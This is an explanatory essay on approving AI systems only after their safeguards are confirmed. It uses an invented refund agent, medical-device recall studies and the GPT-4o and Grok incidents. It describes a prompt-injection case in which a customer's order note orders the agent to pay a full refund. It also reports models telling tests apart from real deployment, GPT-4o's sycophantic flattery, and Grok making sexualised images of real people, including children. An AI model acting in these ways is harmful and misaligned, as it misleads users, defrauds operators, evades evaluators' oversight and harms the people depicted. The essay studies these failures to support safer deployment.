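# Approving AI systems on condition that their safeguards are confirmed first

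## What it means to approve an AI system on conditions

The approver is the person or body that decides whether an AI system may go into real use. An approver who has doubts about a particular risk can approve the system on conditions, which means its makers may release it once they have met stated requirements, such as reducing the risk and showing that they have done so. Drug regulators, planning authorities and security officials have long worked this way. People who write about AI have borrowed their vocabulary, often loosely, and two approvals with the same name can permit quite different things.

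### The system and where it runs

Approval applies to a system, which is more than a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and proposes its own for today's neural networks. It defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A filter on the answers and a database that the model can search are both part of the system.

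A court in China has had to distinguish between an AI model and the system built around it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held the system's developer at fault because it found that components outside the model had drawn out the obscene output.

Many newer AI systems are agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The European Commission expects agents to count as AI systems under EU law because they will usually have some form of interface.

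A system is in production when it is in real use, with real users, data and consequences. In testing, its makers try to keep mistakes from hurting anyone. Some companies add a step in between, called shadow mode, in which the system works on cases but nobody acts on its answers. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money-laundering risk. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule for converting names stripped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A test of the model alone could easily have missed that error. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, asks agencies to check the entire system, including code, model and data, before it enters production.

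Good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes consistent gaps between how AI agents do on standard tests and which real tasks they can do reliably. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

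### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 customer-service conversations a day. The agent looks up the customer's order, reads any notes on it and answers the question. If a refund seems due, it pays out up to $500 without asking anyone. The retailer bought the model from an AI company and built the rest of the system itself.

The makers are worried about the order notes, which customers write. Nearly all are requests like "leave it with the neighbour". But the model receives each note as text, together with the retailer's own instructions, and can't reliably tell information from commands. Someone could write a note claiming that the goods are already back in the warehouse and that the agent must now refund the full price. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. If this worked in one conversation in a thousand,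 the retailer would make ten wrongful refunds a day and could lose $5,000.

The makers can find out how bad the problem is by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 frameworks for managing AI risk and found that different people used "red teaming" to mean different actions. Anyone who promises to "red-team the agent" therefore needs to specify who will attack it and how.

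Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that reduces either the likelihood or the impact of a risk. The retailer could reduce the likelihood with a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels text going into or coming out of a model. The classifier would read each note before the agent does and block any that seem to give orders, along with some innocent notes (false positives). Or the retailer could reduce the impact by lowering the refund limit from $500 to $50. The agent would be just as easy to fool, but fooling it would be less profitable. The classifier is also a safeguard, meaning a mitigation that stops a model from causing harm or from being used to cause it.

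### Four decisions, and who makes them

Suppose the makers bring the refund agent to the approver with the problem of the notes unsolved.

The approver can refuse, which keeps the agent out of production, though perhaps not for good. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it may be unable to approve a high-risk medical device, it sends a "not approvable" letter. eCFR's *§ 814.44 Procedures for review of a PMA*, the federal rule on these reviews, requires the letter to list the deficiencies and, where practical, the measures that would make the application approvable.

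Outright approval makes sense if existing evidence shows that the residual risk (the risk that remains once mitigations are in place) is acceptable. The evidence for the refund agent does not yet show this.

The approver can approve on conditions, for instance that before the agent talks to its first customer, the classifier is in place and stops injected notes. AI companies have made similar decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them could not rule out, from their tests, that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

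The approver can also release and watch. The agent goes live with no requirement attached to the notes, and the retailer corrects whatever goes wrong, perhaps by auditing refunds every evening. To a customer this looks like outright approval. But an approver who approves outright already has evidence that the risk is acceptable, while one who releases and watches finds out in production, with real money, whether it is. Systems approved outright or on conditions need monitoring too, so monitoring alone does not turn an approval into release and watch.

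Real decisions are often more gradual than this. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a study of AI in public services, classifies systems as not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for broader deployment. An approver can make the four decisions again at each step, and can approve a pilot in one shop while refusing a national launch.

The approver differs between organisations. In a small company, the product team may approve its own work. It knows the system best, but it usually has a launch date to meet. Larger organisations may give the decision to an internal board or a senior official. For government computer systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this kind of approval in its *Security Authorization* entry as a senior official's decision to authorise a system to operate and explicitly accept the risk to the organisation,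 individuals and the nation. This definition makes one official responsible for the risk, which a vague sign-off by a committee may not do.

A customer can also be an approver, and may have more to lose than the seller. Tuan and Sanyal point out that the law holds the Vietnamese bank, not its software supplier, liable for a missed sanctions match. Regulators can also forbid a release altogether. One product may need several approvals. For example, the AI company decides whether to release its model, and the retailer decides whether to let customers use the refund agent built on that model. The retailer may be unable to retrain the model, but it can decide what the agent reads and how much it may pay out.

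### Before release or after it

Suppose the approver writes, "Approved, on condition that the classifier for order notes works." This leaves unclear whether the agent can start on Monday. The approver may mean a condition before release, which blocks release until someone confirms that the makers have met it. The approver could equally mean a deferred condition, which lets the agent start on Monday and gives the makers until, say, the end of the quarter to get the classifier working.

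Contract lawyers have separate names for the two kinds of condition. Trans-Lex's *IV.6.10*, an entry in an online collection of commercial law principles, defines a condition precedent as one that gives rise to a right when it occurs, and a condition subsequent as one that ends a right when it occurs. Under a condition precedent, the refund agent gets permission to run when the classifier passes its test. Under a condition subsequent, it has permission from the start but loses it if the classifier hasn't passed by the deadline.

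Writers on AI use both meanings. Tuan and Sanyal propose the verdicts Approved, Conditional and Rejected for company agents. Their "Conditional" keeps an agent out of production until an authorised person has reviewed it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes three very similar verdicts, but its "approved with conditions" lets the system run under limits such as enhanced logging or a mandatory human veto. A manager who knew one scheme and received a certificate from the other could make a serious mistake about whether the system may run.

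Medical device regulation, an older field, also uses "condition" for requirements that come before approval and for those that come after. The FDA can answer an application for a device with an "approvable" letter, which means the agency believes it can approve the device if the applicant supplies certain information or agrees to certain conditions. The rule in the eCFR lists examples of what the agency may require "as a condition to approval". The list includes both an inspection that finds the factory in compliance, which must happen before approval, and post-approval requirements, which apply afterward.

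British planners avoid confusion by sorting conditions by when they are due. The UK government's guidance, *Use of planning conditions*, recommends that a planning permission list its conditions in the order the developer must satisfy them: those due before building work starts, then those due before anyone moves in, then those on monitoring and management afterwards. The guidance also explains that authorities can use conditions to allow a development they would otherwise have had to refuse.

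In European medicine, "conditional approval" is a fixed term for approval that comes before the full data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) entry *Conditional marketing authorisation* describes approval on less comprehensive data than normal, for a medicine that addresses an unmet need. The data must already indicate that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the company should be able to supply the full data later.

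Conditional approval can last for years. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed the 26 cancer medicines that received conditional approval in that period. The median time from approval to the last deadline for meeting the conditions was 3.95 years. By the end of March 2025, ten medicines had moved to standard approval, two had left the pathway and fourteen were still conditional. Ten of those fourteen had not yet reached their final deadline, but the other four had passed theirs.

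Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis (2020) found worse results in an earlier study, *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*. They looked at the studies that regulators had required after giving special early approval to 21 pairings of a cancer drug with a use. After a median of 7.25 years, 40% of the obligations set by the FDA and 61% of those set by the EMA were running late. Regulators accept such delays partly because patients with few other treatments may lose more by waiting for a drug. A shop that wants an AI system to speed up refunds has a weaker case for accepting them.

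The timing of a condition also affects who is under pressure. A company that must meet a condition before release has a strong reason to hurry, since it earns nothing from the system until it does. Once the product is on sale, that incentive is gone and the approver needs a threat. FDA's *PMA Postapproval Requirements*, a page for device makers, says that failure to comply with any post-approval requirement is a reason to withdraw approval. Carrying out that threat means taking away a product that people already use.

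### What "confirmed" adds

Confirmation is evidence, taken from the version that the makers will release, that a mitigation has the required effect. To confirm that a classifier protects the refund agent, somebody has to attack the agent with the classifier switched on and count the refunds. A plan to add the classifier by March, or a report that it is already running, doesn't show the approver whether an injected note can still get money out of the agent.

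NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) makes the same distinction for security controls. Its assessment step is meant to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. The hypothetical classifier could meet the first two criteria and fail the third. Engineers might install it properly, and it might scan every note and flag every suspicious phrase it was built to flag, but an attacker could still get through by writing the note in Portuguese.

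The part about the version is easy to skip. If a retailer tests the agent in May, rewrites its instructions in June and launches it in July, its evidence is about an earlier version. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore report, warn that results for systems with tools and memory may depend substantially on the configuration, and want test reports to record the system version and the test environment. Changes may also come from outside, so *Statement 35* tells agencies to understand what automatic model updates would do in production and whether they can switch them off.

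Organisations can accept all this in principle and still go no further than planning to do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies on severe risks published by developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under one of those policies, the developer should deploy systems only if safeguards "have proven effective". The policy scored 10% for proof that the safeguards were sufficient, because it acknowledged the need for proof but supplied none, and it scored nothing for outside verification.

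*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives an example close to the refund agent's case. If more than 1% of prompt injections succeed in testing before release, the developer might tighten the guardrails and delay deployment until it has validated the mitigations. The 1% is a share of attacks, not of conversations. If forty people a day tried a prompt injection on the invented refund agent and 1% succeeded, the retailer would make a wrongful refund about every two and a half days. If four thousand people a day tried, it would make forty a day. Red-teaming before release can estimate how often an attack works, but it provides little evidence of how many people will try.

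## What happened when AI systems were released first and checked later

The largest record of AI systems put into use with little testing comes from American medicine. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test the device on patients first. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, one that sets out its plan before it collects results from patients.

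If skipping clinical tests lets faults through, we would expect makers to recall untested devices more often than tested ones. (A recall can mean correcting a device on site as well as removing it.) Two research groups have studied whether this happens.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events. Overall, 43.4% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

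Lee and colleagues also read the FDA's public summaries to see whether each maker had reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. The odds of a recall (the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled) were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted this figure for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before or after the start of 2020.

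The early recalls are the most useful to an approver, because a longer test before release has a fair chance of finding a fault that surfaces within months. But the 43.4% is a share of recall events, and most devices were never recalled. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices went without a recall for the first year after clearance, and 91.8% for the first five years.

A year later, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link. Their paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024. The table gives the raw counts. Its last column shows the chance of recall, as estimated by their statistical model, for one typical product, a radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it.

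| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled | Modelled chance of recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The raw counts agree well with the earlier study. With the second and third rows combined, the odds of recall are about 3.1 times those in the first row. The gap shrinks once the model adjusts for other device features. Compared with devices that had a reported study, those with missing study information had a hazard ratio (the relative rate of recalls) of 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore consistent with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues still call this an increased risk because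 they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. That is a loose standard, and their summary sounds more certain than the interval justifies.

Hardware probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone, and whether a device included equipment was the strongest factor in the model (a hazard ratio of 4.45). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. If scanners with AI features tend to reach the market without clinical studies, and scanners break down in ways that software can't, then hardware failures account for some of the 2.8.

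The later estimate may be too low, though. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for safety problems reported after release. If poor testing lets a fault through, and reports of that fault lead to a recall, then comparing only devices with similar reports hides part of the effect of poor testing. Their method also pulls weak effects towards zero, a sensible precaution with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors.

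Neither study shows that a lack of testing causes recalls, since nobody randomly assigned devices to be tested or left untested. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because somebody has to notice the fault first. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. These companies may also sell to more hospitals, which gives more doctors a chance to spot a problem.

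So the device record gives modest support for checking first. Fixing problems after release can also take years. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. They suggest either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that lapse unless confirmatory data arrive. The second option defers the condition, but the regulator would not have to decide to withdraw a product if the data never came.

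### GPT-4o and the missing test

Recall databases contain little about how companies decided that their products were ready, but OpenAI has described that decision for one AI release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

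The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a review process with several stages. OpenAI ran the new model on sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one.

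The update generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the results from the test questions and the A/B test, despite the expert testers' concerns.

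The A/B test was particularly misleading because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly on the same kind of rating. People often enjoy being told they are right, so a model that has learned to please them will score well on such a test because of that flaw. Testing the update on more users would not have corrected this bias, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

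OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new rating signal, better use of memory and fresher data. In its early explanation, the company said it believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Only a test of the combined version, rather than of each change separately, could have caught this.

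OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore already had conditions for release, but none of them covered sycophancy. Its written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but it had no test for it that could stop the launch. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems with hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is an indirect measurement or testers' judgement, and even when A/B test results look good. Before April, it had mostly used its hallucination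 and deception tests to track progress, and had not blocked launches directly because of them.

The company's account of the failure is decent evidence for checking first, as long as the check addresses the right risk. The company was at fault and had reasons to present the failure as an honest oversight, but it also made the embarrassing admission that the decision to launch was "the wrong call". The account can't show that a sycophancy test would have caught the problem, because a weak test might have passed the update and reassured everybody.

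### Grok's image editing

OpenAI could at least give its users the old model back, but around the turn of 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a failure that it could not reverse this way. Its chatbot Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. Users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok in ordinary words to alter it. Grok then published the result on X, so no one could check a picture before the public saw it.

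From late December, large numbers of users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days that followed, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Testers could have found out beforehand whether Grok would undress a person in a photograph, but they could hardly have predicted a fourteenfold rise in demand.

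Estimates of how many of the pictures were sexual vary by source and method. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, which scales up to roughly three million images of men, women and children. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics separately analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% contained people in minimal attire.

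The CCDH's most widely repeated figure is 23,000 sexualised images of children. It is extrapolated from 101 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and did not look at users' requests. The three million therefore include some pictures that Grok generated from text alone, without a real person's photograph. Even the lowest of these estimates is very large for nine days.

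X introduced its restrictions only after the images had spread. On January 8 or 9 (reports differ by a day), it limited Grok's image features to paying users, which reduced the number of images but still let subscribers make them. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that the block applied to everyone, including paying subscribers.

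Even then, X had restricted only part of the system. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that when Reuters reporters later tested the chatbot, it kept making such pictures even after they warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. In late January, the X account could have passed a test that the same company's app would have failed.

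Switching the feature off did not remove the images Grok had already published. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X as of January 15. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct web address, and anyone who had saved a copy still had it. Most of the people in the photographs had never asked to use Grok.

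It is unclear how much X checked beforehand. EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

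Regulators are examining whether X broke the law by releasing the feature in this way. According to the European Commission's January press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to send the Commission a special risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom is asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the British investigation as open in October, and in December Vergnolle was still referring to the Commission's decision as yet to come.

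Of the three cases, Grok most strongly supports confirming safeguards before release. The harmful request needed no clever attack, so a tester could have typed it in and seen the result. X also blocked much of the behaviour on its public account within two weeks of the surge, so at least a partial safeguard was practical. Grok's makers could have built and tested it before opening the feature to the public.

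### Faults that only use revealed

Some faults get past careful testing, and on this point the evidence favours monitoring after release. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest review between 2014 and 2023. Most were implants, and the study was not about AI. Unlike most 510(k) products, these devices were supported by clinical studies. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that makers still had to issue serious recalls for 35.2% of them by July 2025.

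The main studies missed some failures partly because they followed patients for a median of six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A part that wears out in its second year will pass a nine-month trial. Mooghali and colleagues found that most features of the devices and of the evidence for them did not predict which devices would fail, and they conclude that evaluation before release is not enough on its own.

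However, their results do not support dropping it. About 72% of the recalls had causes that existed before the devices went on sale, most often in the design, so a better test could have found them. The quality of the main study also seems to have mattered for the most serious recalls, which affected 33.3% of devices whose study had no comparison group and 6.3% of those whose study had a concurrent one.

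Serious recalls were more common among devices with a required post-approval study (a deferred condition, in the terms used here) than among other devices (40.0% against 22.6%). Regulators may have required studies for devices they already doubted, or the studies may have revealed more faults, so the comparison can't show whether deferring the evidence did any harm.

Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems among recalled AI devices were usage problems, in which people had not used the software as its maker expected. They suggest that these problems may arise when a device moves to a setting unlike its original one. Testing a device in its original hospital, even on many patients, won't show what happens in a different one.

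GPT-4o's sycophancy is the clearest documented example of an AI fault found only after release. OpenAI's test questions, expert testers and A/B test all failed to identify it, but it became plain within two days of general use. OpenAI admits it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and developers can't write tests for uses they don't know about. It now plans in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch, which would reveal some of these uses earlier, among people who had agreed to take part.

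Very rare faults are hard to find except in production. Suppose the invented refund agent pays the wrong customer once in every 50,000 conversations, because of an odd combination of order and note that nobody anticipated. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 2% chance of triggering the fault. In production, at 10,000 conversations a day, it would occur about every five days, but the retailer would learn of it only if somebody was checking the refunds.

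## Deciding whether to require conditions or to release and watch

A check before release saves money only if the system has a fault and the check finds it. The saving is then the difference between what the fault would have cost in production and what it costs to fix beforehand. The makers pay for the check, and for the delay it causes, even if there was nothing to find. An approver should therefore check first when:

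(chance the fault exists) × (chance the check finds it) × (cost in production − cost of fixing it beforehand) > cost of the check + cost of delay

If the left side is smaller, it is cheaper to release and watch.

### The sum for the refund agent

In the invented refund agent example, the approver wants to know whether customers can use order notes to trick the agent into paying wrongful refunds.

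| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the fault exists | 30% | Three of the retailer's last ten launches had a fault this serious |
| Chance red-teaming finds it | 70% | Testers found seven of ten faults that engineers had planted in an old version |
| Cost in production | $230,000 | $5,000 a day for 40 days, until somebody notices it in the monthly accounts, plus $30,000 for repairs |
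| Cost of fixing it beforehand | $20,000 | Building the classifier |
| Cost of the check | $15,000 | Red-teamers' fees |
| Cost of delay | $20,000 | Ten days without the agent, which saves $2,000 a day in staff time |

The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.7 × ($230,000 − $20,000) = $44,100. The check and the delay cost $35,000, so checking first has an expected net saving of $9,100.

That advantage is narrow and depends heavily on the 30% chance of a fault, since the break-even chance is about 24%. If the approver thought the chance was only 10%, the expected saving would be $14,700, and the retailer should release and watch. A product team with a launch date to meet will tend to guess low, so the record of earlier launches is a better basis for the estimate than the team's opinion. For medical devices, recall records can serve the same purpose.

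The check also has to be likely enough to find the fault. If the red-teamers had less than a 56% chance of finding it, their work would not be worth its cost. Running more of OpenAI's existing tests on the GPT-4o update would have added cost and delay with almost no chance of finding its sycophancy.

Better monitoring can also change the answer. Suppose the retailer compared each day's refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods and stopped the losses within two days. The fault would then cost $40,000 in production, and finding it before launch would save only $4,200 on average. A retailer that already checks refunds this way has little reason to delay the launch for this fault.

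Some of the loss might have happened anyway. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems that nobody has yet validated in practice, recommends separating the losses the AI adds from total losses by comparing the loss with a stated alternative. If the retailer's human staff would have paid two of the ten wrongful refunds a day, the agent adds only eight. The expected saving from checking then falls to $35,700, barely more than the $35,000 that checking costs.

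Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the agent is sound, which has a 70% chance, and the testers wrongly report a fault one time in ten. The retailer then spends $20,000 on a classifier it doesn't need, which takes $1,400 off the average gain from checking. The classifier would also keep blocking innocent notes. At 50 a day and $4 of staff time each, this would cost $73,000 a year, or about $5,100 after allowing for the 7% chance of a false alarm. The advantage of checking first would shrink from $9,100 to about $2,600. (If the fault is real, the retailer needs the classifier whether it checks or watches, so the running cost makes no difference.)

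### Irreversible harm

The sum uses averages, which can hide a rare but disastrous loss. Srivastava recommends also working through a severe but plausible scenario without giving it a probability. For the refund agent, someone might post a note that works online on a Friday night. If one in ten conversations used it that Saturday and Sunday, the retailer would pay out $1 million. The approver has to ask whether the retailer could survive this, however unlikely it is.

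If the agent gave a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no later correction would make the address secret again, whereas lost money can be replaced. Srivastava does not convert such harm into money, and holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. The rule is strict, since almost any system has some tiny chance of doing permanent harm, but it stops an approver from offsetting such harm against savings in staff time.

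Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a less absolute argument for caution. They considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. If people will learn more about the value of the wild land by waiting, then waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

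An example shows how large this value can be. Suppose the invented retailer is considering letting the agent read out delivery addresses. The feature would earn $100,000 if it is safe and do $200,000 of lasting harm if it isn't, and the chance of harm is 30%. (Srivastava would not put a price on the harm, but doing so here illustrates the argument.) Releasing the feature now is worth $10,000 on average (0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $200,000), which favours release. Now suppose a conclusive test would take long enough to cost the retailer a tenth of the gain. Waiting for the test is worth $63,000 on average (0.7 × $90,000), because the retailer can drop the feature if it proves unsafe.

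If the retailer could instead reverse the damage after losing only $20,000, releasing at once would be worth $64,000, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is therefore valuable in this example almost entirely because the damage can't be reversed.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on the information arriving with time, whether or not anybody develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. The equivalent for AI is a fault that testers can find without any users. For example, they can write injected notes and see whether they work. If a fault appears only when thousands of people use a system in ways its makers never imagined, waiting without letting anyone use it may teach testers nothing.

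### Harm to other people

A retailer that pays wrongful refunds loses its own money, so it has good reason to weigh the risks and benefits honestly. But the women whose photographs Grok altered gained nothing from the feature, and much of the harm to them would never cost xAI money. An approver should count harm to everyone, though one who works for the company may be tempted to count only the harm it will have to pay for.

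Lawsuits could correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. The choice depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

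The mathematics is in an earlier paper. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supposes that a company spends an amount *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. A company that fears only lawsuits minimises something else:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

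Here *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of everything the company owns. The company can't pay more than *y*, so it ignores any harm beyond that. It takes too little care unless victims always sue and it can always pay.

The same adjustment applies to the release rule. Suppose the invented agent has a different fault, which also does $230,000 of harm, but to customers. If they have only an even chance of tracing the harm and suing, the company expects to pay $115,000. Its expected saving from the check is then $19,950, less than the $35,000 cost, so it releases and watches. If it also owns only $60,000, its expected saving falls to $2,100. The expected saving for everyone together is still $44,100, which is more than the check costs, so the check is still worth making.

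Shavell also argues that a regulator who can't see each company's risk has to set one safety standard for all, which makes safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. In his numerical example, lawsuits alone work better than a uniform standard when companies own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance. In many cases it is best to use both. With the richer companies, the regulator can then lower the required spending on care from about $86 to $70, because the threat of lawsuits leads most of them to spend more anyway.

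This argument is much stronger against a national rule for every AI system than against an approver who examines a single system. The retailer's approver can see that the agent pays out up to $500 and write a condition that fits that limit. But Shavell's point about administrative cost applies to both, because every system's check costs money, while courts become involved only after somebody is hurt.

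Lawsuits and watching won't help much if nobody notices the harm. Suppose the refund agent wrongly rejects more claims from people who write imperfect English. Each customer sees one rejection and can't compare it with other people's. Few would sue, and the retailer's accounts might even improve. A tester could find the fault by submitting the same claim in fluent and in broken English. When an approver expects a fault to stay hidden in use, the fact that the company expects to lose little from it is a reason to check before release.

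### Waiting to learn about AI

Economists have applied the argument about irreversible choices to AI as a whole. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove harmful. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others gradually.

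In the model's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Better technology deserves more caution in this model because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less to the total benefit when growth is faster.

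Adoption is so slow partly because a year without a disaster provides little information. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that 20 such years would lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to only about 8%. The invented retailer can learn faster, because a ten-day check that finds nothing lowers the chance of the order-note fault from 30% to about 11%. An approver should not take decades of delay as a guide for a single product, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

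Their point about incentives applies better here. Companies that bear only part of the harm adopt too early and may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest barring the technology from the most harmful sectors until the risk is low enough. They also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse, which is a reason to require safeguards and then allow the system's release.

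### Learning only from use

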